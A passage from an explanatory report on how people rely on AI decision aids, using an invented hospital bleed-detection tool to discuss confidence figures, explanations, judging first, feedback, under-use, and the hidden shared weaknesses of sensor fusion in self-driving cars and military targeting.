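People notice an AI's confidence figures. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. It is less clear whether the figures improve people's decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites an experiment in which confidence figures helped people match their trust to the model but did not by themselves improve joint decisions. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with an AI, the displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the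 AI's answer. The same paper cites medical research in which confidence scores did make diagnoses more accurate.

The results may be mixed partly because a radiologist can't tell from a low figure whether she would do any better herself. The figure is more useful as a reason to get new information, for example by repeating the scan or finding last year's.

The figures also have to be accurate. A tool's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the readings it marks as 80 percent certain are right. If the hospital's tool displayed 95 percent on the blurred scans instead of 79, the radiologist would expect 5 errors among the 100 scans, but there would be 21.

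People can learn to correct for this. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants predicted whether an AI's answer was right from its stated confidence alone, and their predictions improved over repeated trials. To do the same, the radiologist would have to find out which readings were wrong, and then learn that this tool is right about 79 percent of the time when it displays 95 percent. If the tool displayed 97 percent on both clean and blurred scans, she couldn't correct for it, because the figure wouldn't distinguish them. Before showing the tool's confidence figures to anyone, the hospital should therefore compare them with the tool's accuracy on the hospital's own scans, and repeat the comparison after any change of scanner or software.

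*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* cites an experiment in which people were more accurate when researchers presented the AI as more confident than it was. Exaggerating confidence may help when people ignore too much good advice. But it would also make them more likely to accept wrong advice, so it is a poor method for a tool whose errors can kill.

### Stating known limitations

The hospital can tell the radiologist which scans the tool reads badly instead of giving a number. Ventura and colleagues tested this kind of notice on 418 people in the UK, who judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. All saw a melanoma score, a score for how familiar the image was to the model, and a map of the areas that influenced it. Some had seen examples beforehand of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. One group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture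 could change the AI's answer a lot.

Only this last notice affected how well people's ratings of single cases matched the AI's performance, and only in some analyses. Once the researchers allowed for people's general tendency to trust AI, the notice made no clear difference to their answers on a 30-item questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference.

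The set of 15 cases that a person happened to see explained about 31 percent of the variation in how well calibrated their case ratings were, while the introduction explained about 3 percent. The researchers conclude that experience matters more than advance information. That may be true, but part of the result comes from how they measured calibration, which was the gap between a person's rating and the AI's performance on the cases that person saw. Even if everyone had rated every case at 70 percent, the gap would have varied between sets because the AI's performance did. The set explained only about 6 percent of the variation in the ratings themselves.

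The participants also gave only ratings and never had to accept or reject a diagnosis, so the experiment provides little evidence about reliance. But it does suggest that a paragraph in the training manual won't have much effect. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent the crashes in Volvo's tests either.

A notice seems more likely to work if it appears on the scan it concerns. "This scan is blurred, and the tool misreads about one in five blurred scans" gives the radiologist something to act on at the right moment. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites supporting research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which showing where and why an AI might fail improved reliance more than a general account of its reasoning did. Such notices are possible only if the developers know about the weakness and the software can recognise the condition.

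### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let people check the machine's reasoning and reject the answer if the reasoning is bad, but in practice it often changes how they feel more than what they decide. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people did a hard task in three stages. They were right 37.0 percent of the time alone, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after also seeing an explanation, while their confidence rose over the three stages. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time. They would have done much better by following it every time, but the explanations did not persuade them to.

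Raees and Papangelis list two common kinds of explanation as having no effect on appropriate reliance. One shows similar past cases, and the other shows which features of the input mattered. They add that other studies have found that explanations cause over-reliance. An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right, or plausible when the answer is wrong.

Explanations work better when people can check them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance only if checking them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check them.

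In the hospital, an outline around the suspected blood is easy to check, so it should help with the tool's 25 false marks a day. It can't help much with the 5 missed bleeds, because the tool draws no outline when it finds no blood. She has to read the whole scan to check a "no bleeding" result.

### Fluent answers and cognitive surrender

Language models can produce a confident, well-organised explanation for anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people can mistake this fluency for accuracy or expertise. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 participants saw explanations in different styles. Longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

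Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a defined part of a task, such as a sum, and keeps thinking about the rest.

In their first experiment, 359 participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short rationale each time. Participants who had the chatbot consulted it on about half of the puzzles, and they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones.

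Participants without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0 percent when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5 percent when it was set to answer incorrectly. Both figures include puzzles on which they never consulted it. Access also raised average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 percent, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence did not clearly fall among people who faced more wrong answers. An overseer may therefore feel sure of a reading after consulting a model without having any better grounds for it than before.

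People readily accepted wrong answers, but this doesn't show that they had stopped thinking. Someone who finds a puzzle confusing, and knows that chatbots usually solve such puzzles, has good reason to accept the answer. The people who chose to consult the chatbot were probably also the least sure of their own answers. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. What to call this behavior matters less to a designer than how often people accepted right answers (92.7 percent) compared with wrong ones (79.8 percent), a small difference for people who are supposed to catch errors.

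AI advice can also discourage people from admitting uncertainty. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who received AI advice were less willing to withhold an answer, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, so the effect may differ with a more reliable AI. The finding still gives the hospital a reason to add a third button, "can't tell", which sends the scan to a colleague.

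If the hospital uses a language model to draft its reports, "No acute bleeding is seen" will read equally smoothly whether the model had strong evidence or almost none. The draft should be short, link each finding to a place on the image, and show separately which parts of the scan the model could not assess. Spatola reports from experiments that people relied more over time on formats designed to give direct answers, and that this reliance later made them worse at detecting even obvious errors. Drafts that save time in the first month could therefore lower the catch rate several months later.

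### Asking for the person's judgement first

Cognitive forcing means designing the work so that people must think about a case before accepting the machine's answer. In its best-known form, they commit to their own answer before seeing the machine's. The idea is that a radiologist who has already written "bleed" will notice if the tool's answer is "no bleeding", whereas one who saw the tool's answer first may look only for confirmation.

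In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, point out that participants often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing questions on 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained a planted error. Some people were asked what a plan assumed, and others were asked what would happen if a step changed. Those asked about assumptions missed the fewest errors. They missed significantly fewer than people asked the "what if" question, but not significantly fewer than people asked no question. Users thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so a hospital shouldn't choose between designs by asking which one its staff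 prefer.

The heart-sound study of a failing AI found no benefit from judging a recording before seeing the AI's answer. In the last block, where every AI answer was wrong, participants who judged first were right on 52 percent of recordings, and those who saw the AI's answer first were right on 65 percent. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely, so the 12.5-point gap in that block (standard error about 7) could be chance. However, the groups did differ significantly in how their performance changed over the four blocks.

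Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the machine. Among those who judged first, unaided accuracy stayed roughly level as the AI got worse, but their confidence in their unaided answers fell, and fell sooner than their trust in the AI. The participants had read that the AI was 96 percent accurate. A doctor who believes that and keeps disagreeing with the machine may reasonably conclude that she is wrong. Recording her answer first then gives her a long list of apparent mistakes. If this explanation is right, people who are required to answer first also need some way of finding out who was right.

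A trial with a much better AI gives a different reason for caution. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 clinicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Clinicians who judged first scored 75 percent with conventional resources and 82 percent after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent. The difference between 82 and 85 percent could be due to chance, but the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

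The AI alone scored about 87 percent, so clinicians who followed it closely usually did better. The trial did not test how well they would have caught a serious error, but it suggests that making their own judgment first can lead people to keep a worse answer, which is a drawback when the machine is better than they are.

In the trial, the AI also tended to repeat clinicians' answers when they entered them before it produced its analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48 percent of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3 percent when the AI did. Because a second opinion influenced by the first is a weak check, the hospital's software should produce the tool's reading without access to the radiologist's answer and show it after the radiologist has answered.

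Judging first makes most sense where the person is good at the task alone and accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm. But it takes time, because the radiologist has to read every scan in full. The hospital could require it only for scans of patients on blood thinners and for a small sample of other scans. The sample would provide the initial answers needed to calculate her relative reliance, and might help her keep her skills up.

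### Feedback and training on failures

A radiologist can learn when to trust the tool only if she finds out when it was wrong. Ventura's participants saw 15 cases without learning the correct diagnoses, and their ratings did not become better calibrated over that time. Shaw and Nave told some of the 450 participants in their third experiment immediately whether each answer was right, and paid them for correct ones. These participants rejected 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92.2 percent compared with 87.6, so they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

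This is one of the clearest improvements in the research on reliance, but Shaw and Nave always combined feedback with payment, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Even with both, participants accepted more than half of the wrong answers. A computer can also show the answer to a puzzle immediately, whereas a missed bleed may be discovered days later at another hospital, or never.

The radiologist will also hear about a biased sample of the tool's errors. Surgeons see the patients whose scans the tool marked, so she hears about false marks quickly. A patient whom the tool wrongly cleared may go home without anyone noticing the error. If she learns only about false marks, she may conclude that the tool is oversensitive and start to dismiss correct ones. The hospital should also check cleared patients for later scans and readmissions, and report both kinds of error together.

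A radiologist would also learn slowly from her own cases. The tool misses 5 bleeds in 1,000 scans, so if she checks 50 scans a day, she would encounter a missed bleed about every four days, and she might not recognise it. The department can speed up her learning by collecting the tool's known errors there and mixing them with correct readings for her to work through, with the answer shown after each one.

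There is little direct evidence that teaching people how an AI fails helps them trust it appropriately. Including low-confidence predictions in Ventura's introductory examples made no difference, but one or two examples barely count as training. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* lists as an open question whether teaching people how language models fail would protect them from cognitive surrender. Training can also make people trust the AI too little. Raees and Papangelis list a poor impression of the AI among the factors that made reliance less appropriate. An afternoon spent on the tool's worst mistakes might teach radiologists to ignore it, so the hospital should measure afterwards whether they accept fewer of its wrong readings and still accept the right ones.

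### When people don't use the machine

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026), a trial in UK general practice, shows how under-reliance can remove most of a tool's benefit. The trial randomly assigned 96 practices to receive an AI stethoscope that checks for heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and valve disease, and 109 to continue as usual. After 12 months, the practices with the stethoscope had diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others. The plausible range was 0.86 to 1.02, so the largest plausible increase was 2 percent.

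Doctors hardly used the AI stethoscope. The TRICORDER protocol let them decide when to use it, and 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations, about 13 each. According to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*, 70 percent of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently after 12 months. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf quotes a researcher who says that use fell in some practices because the device added steps to routine care and didn't connect well with the record system.

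Patients whom doctors did examine with the stethoscope were 2.33 times as likely as similar patients in the other practices to be diagnosed with heart failure, and 3.45 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. But the biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that this comparison is no longer randomised. The researchers could trace the records of only about half of the examined patients, and had to match them with apparently similar people. Doctors may well have used the device on patients whose hearts already worried them, and who would have been diagnosed more often anyway. The trial therefore shows that supplying the stethoscopes did not raise detection of heart failure, but it does not show how much regular use would have achieved.

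Some of the low use had causes other than misplaced distrust. About two-thirds of the patients whom the stethoscope flagged for heart failure did not have it. That may be an acceptable rate of false alarms for a condition that a blood test and a heart scan can confirm, but a busy doctor could reasonably disagree. Another doctor may trust the device completely but not use it because it takes too long to set up. Better explanations or a course on AI would do little for her, but connecting the device to the record system might help.

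The usual measures also miss cases in which nobody used the tool. A log of 12,725 examinations can show how often doctors followed the result, but it contains nothing about the patients whom nobody examined. If a hospital's radiologists can choose whether to open the tool's reading, the hospital needs to count the scans for which they didn't open it, and how many of those they misread.

Overconfidence also causes under-reliance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. Feedback on their own errors may help such people more than anything developers can add to the tool.

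### Choosing among the remedies

The hospital should measure both kinds of reliance before changing anything, because a remedy for one can worsen the other. A radiologist who accepts 99.5 percent of the machine's correct readings and 90 percent of its wrong ones needs help noticing errors. One who accepts 90 percent of correct readings and 30 percent of wrong ones already catches most errors, but she overrides 97 correct readings a day, and a warning to be more careful could lead her to override even more.

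| Measure | Miscalibration it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence for each case | Equal trust in cases where the machine's reliability differs | Mixed. People notice the figures but don't always decide better, and the figures must be accurate |
| Notices of known limitations | Over-reliance on types of case the machine handles badly | Weak. General notices had small, inconsistent effects on lay people's ratings |
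| Explanations | Over-reliance or under-reliance, if people can check the explanation easily | Mixed. Many have no effect or only raise confidence, while those that point to specific evidence do better |
| Judging first, or answering forcing questions | Over-reliance | Conflicting. Some experiments found a benefit, the heart-sound study found none, and it can cost accuracy when the machine is better than the person |
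| Feedback on outcomes | Both | Promising. Rejection of wrong answers doubled in one large experiment, but on puzzles and combined with payment |
| Training that includes failures | Over-reliance, especially where errors are rare | Very little direct evidence, and a risk of causing under-reliance |
| Fitting the tool into routine work | Under-reliance caused by inconvenience | A large randomised trial shows the problem, but it did not test the remedy |

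## Combining several sensors without hiding their shared weaknesses

So far, the hospital's tool has used only the head scan. Suppose the vendor offers a new version that also uses the patient's previous scan, blood results and list of medicines, and combines everything into one percentage chance of a bleed (the hospital's figures are still invented). The radiologist then has to decide how far to trust a number based on four sources, any of which could be old or wrong.

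Engineers call this use of several kinds of input multimodal sensing, and the step that combines them sensor fusion. Most research on how fusion fails comes from work on self-driving cars, which combine cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses).

### What fusion gains

Each sensor makes up for some of the others' limits. Cameras record colour and texture but measure distance poorly and work badly in the dark. Lidar measures distance precisely but records no colour. Radar works in rain and fog and measures speed, but its resolution is coarser.

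*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of one research perception system on recorded drives, using a standard detection score from 0 to 1. The camera-only version scored 0.356, the lidar-only version 0.647, and the version with both 0.685. The combined score was nearly double the camera-only score but only 6 percent higher than the lidar-only score.

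Some tasks depend on a single type of sensor, even in a system that combines several. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) introduced faults into Apollo, Baidu's driving software. When they shifted the camera's colour balance, Apollo sometimes mistook green traffic lights for red and yellow ones for green. Lidar could not correct these errors because it does not detect colour.

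Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) explain in *SoK* that designers can combine sensor data early or late. In early fusion, the software combines raw or lightly processed data before detecting objects. For example, it might match each lidar point to a spot on the camera image and then search the combined data for objects. Faint evidence from two sensors can add up to a detection that neither would support alone. But the sensors have to be precisely aligned, and the software never produces separate camera and lidar conclusions to compare.

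In late fusion, each sensor has its own software, which produces a conclusion such as "pedestrian here", and a final step matches the conclusions. Developers can test each sensor's software separately, and any disagreement shows up in the final step. But each sensor's software discards weak evidence before it can be combined with evidence from the other sensors. Many designs fall between late fusion and merging raw data, and merge partly processed data.

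Late fusion also needs a rule for when only one branch detects something. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 (an invented figure). If the car brakes when either detects a pedestrian, it fails to brake only when both miss. If it brakes only when both detect one, it fails for about two pedestrians in 1,000, which is worse than using one sensor. But braking when either sensor detects something also means braking for every false alarm from either, and the driver behind may not stop in time. Anyone who claims that a second sensor adds safety should therefore say which kind of error it reduces.

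### The common-cause calculation

Suppose each of two sensors fails once in 1,000 uses, and the system fails only if both do (these figures are also invented). If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together once in 1,000 × 1,000 uses, or once in a million.

Now suppose that 5 percent of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables the other sensor too. This is a common-cause failure, and it changes the result:

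chance that both fail = (0.05 × 0.001) + (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009.

That is about once in 20,000 uses, or 50 times as often as if the sensors failed independently. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, the shared failures. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the fraction of failures that are shared.

| Design | All sensors fail about once in |
|---|---|
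| Two sensors, no shared causes | 1,000,000 uses |
| Two sensors, 5% of failures shared | 20,000 uses |
| Three sensors, 5% of failures shared by all three | 20,000 uses |
| Two sensors, 1% of failures shared | 90,000 uses |
| Two sensors, each ten times as reliable, 5% of failures shared | 200,000 uses |

A third sensor with the same weakness as the first two adds almost no protection. Separating the sensors' power supplies, or choosing a sensor that works on a different physical principle, may add much more.

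The fraction of failures that sensors share is hard to measure. A developer who has recorded 60 failures of one sensor, none of them shared, can be about 95 percent confident that the fraction is below 5 percent. If the sensor fails once per 1,000 uses, recording those failures takes about 60,000 uses. To justify a joint failure rate near one in a million, the fraction would have to be below about 0.1 percent, and showing that would take about 3,000 failures in 3 million uses, again with none shared. Developers therefore also have to look for shared causes. Weather, a common clock, a loose mounting and a wrong map can all affect several sensors. Training data can too, if the camera and lidar software both learned from drives that lacked the same rare object.

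Strong light can overexpose the camera and saturate the lidar at the same time. Tian and colleagues found that this combination made Apollo commit many more safety violations in simulation. When they recreated some of these violations with a real car, 92 percent happened again, the highest share among the five kinds of fault they tested on the road. They chose situations that had already gone wrong in simulation, so the figure doesn't measure how often strong light causes violations in general. When the camera and lidar lost different parts of the scene, Apollo could often use one to fill the gap in the other.

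The hospital's new version would have shared causes of error too. If a nurse puts the wrong wristband on a patient, the scan and the blood results both go into another patient's record, where they may agree perfectly but describe the wrong person.

### How automation enlarges one weakness

A person who reads two instruments can stop and think when something looks odd. In an automated car, the fused estimate goes straight to the software that plans the route and from there to the brakes and steering, and each stage relies on the previous one being right. The 737 MAX's flight software similarly moved the aircraft's nose in response to one faulty sensor. A wrong estimate can also take effect before anybody notices it. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 15 metres in the half second a person might need to realise that something is wrong.

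Installing the same system in many cars multiplies the number of joint failures. Suppose a company runs 3,000 cars, each of which depends on the fused estimate in 100 critical moments a day (invented figures), for a total of 300,000 across the fleet. If the sensors failed independently, both would fail together about once every three days. If 5 percent of failures were shared, both would fail together about 15 times a day.

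Those 15 failures would probably not be spread evenly. Low sun could make many cars heading west on the same evening fail within minutes, and a faulty software update could affect every car from the same morning. With human drivers, one person's misjudgement doesn't spread to 2,999 others. Shared software also has an advantage, because the company can correct the whole fleet at once after it finds the fault.

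### What tests of driving perception found

Systems that combine sensors often rely on them unevenly, and may depend almost entirely on one. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026), Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested five designs that combine a camera with radar, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distance. They degraded one sensor's recorded data at a time and left the other's intact.

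Mild motion blur in the camera image cut the detection scores of the two object detectors by 14 and 20 percent, and strong blur cut both by 25 percent. Blur affected distance estimates more. Mild blur raised their average error by less than 50 percent in one design, about 100 percent in another and 251 percent in the worst. Stronger blur raised the worst design's error by about 390 percent.

Radar faults had little effect. With 70 percent of the radar points missing, detection scores fell by less than 3 percent and distance errors rose by about 4 percent at most, probably because the designs made little use of radar. The object detectors typically proposed objects from the camera image and kept only the radar points that matched them. Radar used this way can't be much of a backup if the camera fails.

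Zhou and colleagues used only simulated faults, and they did not test early-fusion designs because the code for those was not public. They also never degraded both sensors together, so their results show dependence on one sensor but do not measure the size of a shared fraction.

Research designs from a few years earlier had the same imbalance, with lidar as the dominant sensor. In 2024, Xie and colleagues took two models trained on cameras and lidar together and removed all lidar points outside a 90-degree wedge in front of the car. One model's detection score fell by 89 percent, from 0.685 to 0.079, and the other's by 95 percent, from 0.645 to 0.034. With no lidar at all, both scores fell to zero. Without the cameras, they fell by only 9 and 11 percent.

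The first model's 0.079 is also far below the 0.356 that the same design scored when the researchers trained it on cameras alone. Training with both sensors had left it much worse at using cameras alone. These numbers come from research models and shouldn't be applied to robotaxis now on the road, whose makers may train for the loss of a sensor. They are still a good reason to ask a vendor for the score with each sensor removed.

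Apollo, a commercial driving software system, tolerated camera faults much better than lidar faults. Tian and colleagues found fewer than one safety violation per 100 test scenarios when they misaligned the camera, but more than 90 when they misaligned the lidar. Their method searched for the most damaging version of each fault and counted blocked traffic and unfinished trips as violations, as well as collisions, so these are not crash rates.

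There is little evidence on how well sensor fusion withstands deliberate attacks. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on driving perception. In 41 of them, the attack altered the raw input to a sensor. Only 7 studies targeted systems that fuse sensors, and only 15 included real-world tests. Sixteen proposed some form of fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack in question. Khan and colleagues attribute this partly to a widespread assumption that fusion is inherently secure, and partly to experiments being much harder to run on several sensors at once.

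*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) used a separate simulation to examine what happens when camera and lidar data contain the same false object in the same place. The software accepted the object as real in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5 percent). The researchers altered recorded data and did not attempt the attack physically, so the figure doesn't show how feasible it would be on a road. It does show that matching data from both sensors can be enough for the software to accept an object that isn't there.

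### What a fused display hides from the overseer

Suppose a camera puts the vehicle ahead at 30 metres, radar puts it at 90, and each sensor is usually off by about 2 metres (invented figures). A standard way to combine two readings, x₁ and x₂, with typical errors s₁ and s₂, is to give the more precise one more weight:

fused distance = (x₁/s₁² + x₂/s₂²) ÷ (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

typical error of the fused distance = √(1 ÷ (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)).

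This gives 60 metres, a distance neither sensor supports, with a typical error of 1.4 metres. The second formula doesn't contain the readings, so the stated error is 1.4 metres whether the sensors agree exactly or differ by 60 metres. The overseer sees "60 m, ±1.4", which looks more certain than either sensor's reading alone and gives no sign that one of them must be badly wrong. Well-designed systems check for such gaps before combining the readings, but the overseer can't tell from the fused figure whether this happened.

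Agreement between sensors can mislead too. If both sensors place a vehicle 20 metres too far away for the same reason, their readings will match. Sensors that share their errors therefore agree more often than independent ones, and the overseer may take this as a reason for confidence. In the common-cause example, once one sensor has failed, the chance that the other has also failed is about 5 percent. A second sensor's agreement therefore makes an undetected failure about 20 times less likely, rather than the 1,000 times that someone would calculate by assuming independence.

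An overseer who sees only the fused output has no separate evidence with which to correct it. This follows from what the screen shows, but claims about how people behave in front of such a display are mostly inference. The experiments by Xie, Zhou, Tian, Khan and their colleagues measured what software did, not what an overseer noticed. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on attacks against AI and found 9 that dealt meaningfully with human factors. They narrowed the list by keyword and automatic comparison before checking it by hand, so they may have missed some, but the true share is probably still tiny.

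The closest evidence comes from people who used a single tool, and it suggests that they do not reliably notice a conflict even when it is in front of them. In one block of the heart-sound study, each sound came with the wrong picture, but few participants realised that the AI was failing. Showing disagreement may therefore be necessary but not enough, and nobody has yet shown how best to display it.

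### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two US missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. How far AI contributed is in dispute.

The most detailed account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. According to them, US records still listed the site as a military facility, although satellite images show walls separating the school from the neighbouring base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The old classification went into Maven, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders,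 and the site became a recommended target for the first day.

The officials say some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. It is unclear why they expected this. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from such a team reviewed the site, though the officials don't know whether a review would have caught the mistake.

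Palantir denies that its software was at fault, saying that no evidence points to a software failure and that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence. The Los Angeles Times article also cites two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts, who said that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These additions show that such checks were possible, but not who should have provided them earlier.

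The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. It said in September that the strike was still under investigation and that the United States does not target civilians. Lawmakers had demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials said in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had not released it. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that month that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding.

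Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, we can't conclude from this case that AI caused the strike. If the officials' account is right, though, designers can address two problems. First, staff expected a check that the supplier says was never its job, so a safety document should name who checks the age of each input. Second, if several of the 150 inputs repeat one old database entry, they count as a single source, however complete the combined picture looks. Comparing the inputs with one another could not have revealed the analyst's note either, because the note was not among them. Somebody would have had to look at a recent image of the site.

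### Design responses and what they cost

A consistency check compares the sensors before combining them, so it can't catch an error they share, whatever its settings. Two sensors that are each off by about 2 metres should differ by about 2.8 metres, so the gap of 60 metres is an obvious fault. Smaller gaps are harder to judge. If the software flags every gap more than three times the usual size, ordinary random errors trigger it in about 0.27 percent of comparisons, which is almost 100 false flags an hour at ten comparisons a second. Requiring the gap to last half a second would remove most of them, but at 30 metres a second the car would travel 15 metres in that time.

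Reliability-weighted fusion weights each sensor by how well it is working at the time. In fog, for example, the software could rely more on radar. This requires a component that accurately estimates each sensor's current reliability, and that component can also fail. If it underestimates a working sensor's reliability, it removes a safeguard without anybody noticing. The designs that Zhou and colleagues tested already gave doubtful radar readings less weight, which protected them against bad radar data, but they had no equally effective way to rely less on a blurred camera.

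Xie and colleagues found that adding examples with missing camera images to the training data did little to help models cope when cameras failed. A different method, training first on partly hidden images, raised one model's score from 0.235 to 0.276 when cameras were missing.

Instead of the single percentage, the hospital's display could show the overseer "Scan: bleed likely. Record: bleed unlikely. Medicines list: 14 months old." The age must be counted from when somebody last confirmed the information, because a record that software copied this morning may contain a fact from years ago. The acceptable age depends on the input. Last year's scan is useful for comparison, but a year-old medicines list may leave out the blood thinner the patient started in spring.

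These details take up the radiologist's attention, and if every scan comes with a warning, she will learn to dismiss the warnings. The software could show dates in small type and flag an input only when it is past its age limit and the conclusion would change without it. Checking the second condition would require repeating the calculation without that input, which takes some computing time.

An independent channel gives the overseer evidence that has not gone through the fusion software. Opening the original scan protects the radiologist against mistakes in combining the inputs, but not against a blurred scan or a wrong wristband. To catch those, she would have to phone the ward. In a car, the designer could reserve one camera for the remote assistant, but the fused estimate would then lose that camera's data.

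The benefit has limits even when the channel works. Suppose an overseer with independent evidence catches half of the joint sensor failures in time. The system then fails once in 40,000 uses instead of once in 20,000, which is still 25 times the rate calculated by assuming that the sensors fail independently.

The last response is a safe fallback for when the sensors conflict or one of them fails. The 2024 results suggest that a car that has lost its lidar should slow down and pull over using a separate camera-only model, which scored 0.356, rather than its fused model, which scored 0.079 on the remaining data. The company would have to build, test and update this second model, and the car would have to recognise that its lidar had failed. Because a shared cause can affect many cars at once, the company also needs to plan for many of them stopping together, as some robotaxis did in the San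 Francisco power cut.

As a fallback, the hospital could withhold the percentage and refer the scan to the radiologist. That works for a few scans a day, but if the records system went down and the tool referred all 1,000, the reviews would take 83 hours. Switching back to the version that uses the scan alone would be better, if the hospital has kept it and still tests it.

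## Testing the person and the machine together, before and during use

The hospital now has a tool, a rule for referring scans and a radiologist with a defined job. It may have tested each one separately, but it doesn't yet know how they perform together. Before testing them together, it should write down what result would count as success, because the same result can pass one reasonable criterion and fail another.

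### Choosing the success criterion

In the hospital example, where all the figures are invented, the radiologist checks all 1,000 of the tool's daily readings, catches half of its errors and overrides 2 percent of its correct readings. Together they produce about 34 wrong readings a day. If she read every scan without the tool, she would make 40 errors.

| Criterion | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
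| Fewer wrong readings than the machine alone | 34, against 30 | Fails |
| No more wrong readings than the person alone | 34, against 40 | Passes |
| At most 70 units of harm a day, with a missed bleed as 10 and a false mark as 1 | 65 | Passes |
| At most 3 missed bleeds a day | 3.4 | Fails |

Comparing the person-machine pair with the machine alone shows what the person's checking adds, and comparing it with the person alone shows whether patients are worse off than before the hospital bought the tool. A pair could pass both tests and still miss too many bleeds, so the hospital also needs to state the maximum harm it will accept.

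The trial of physicians with GPT-4 gave a similarly split result. Physicians with access to the model scored 2 points higher than those without it, and according to Sánchez, the plausible range for this difference runs from 4 points worse to 8 points better. The trial therefore supports the claim that physicians with access score no more than 5 points worse than physicians alone, but not the claim that they score no more than 3 points worse. Physicians with access also scored far below the model alone.

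A claim that one method is "no worse than" another always needs such a margin, because no finite test can show that two rates are exactly equal. The Swedish breast-screening trial also counted the cancers found between screening rounds, which came to 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with the standard method. The researchers concluded that AI support was no worse, although the plausible range includes 18 percent more of these cancers with AI support. A hospital should choose its margin before it sees the data, for the same reason that it should fix its loss values in advance.

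### Comparing the person, the machine and the pair

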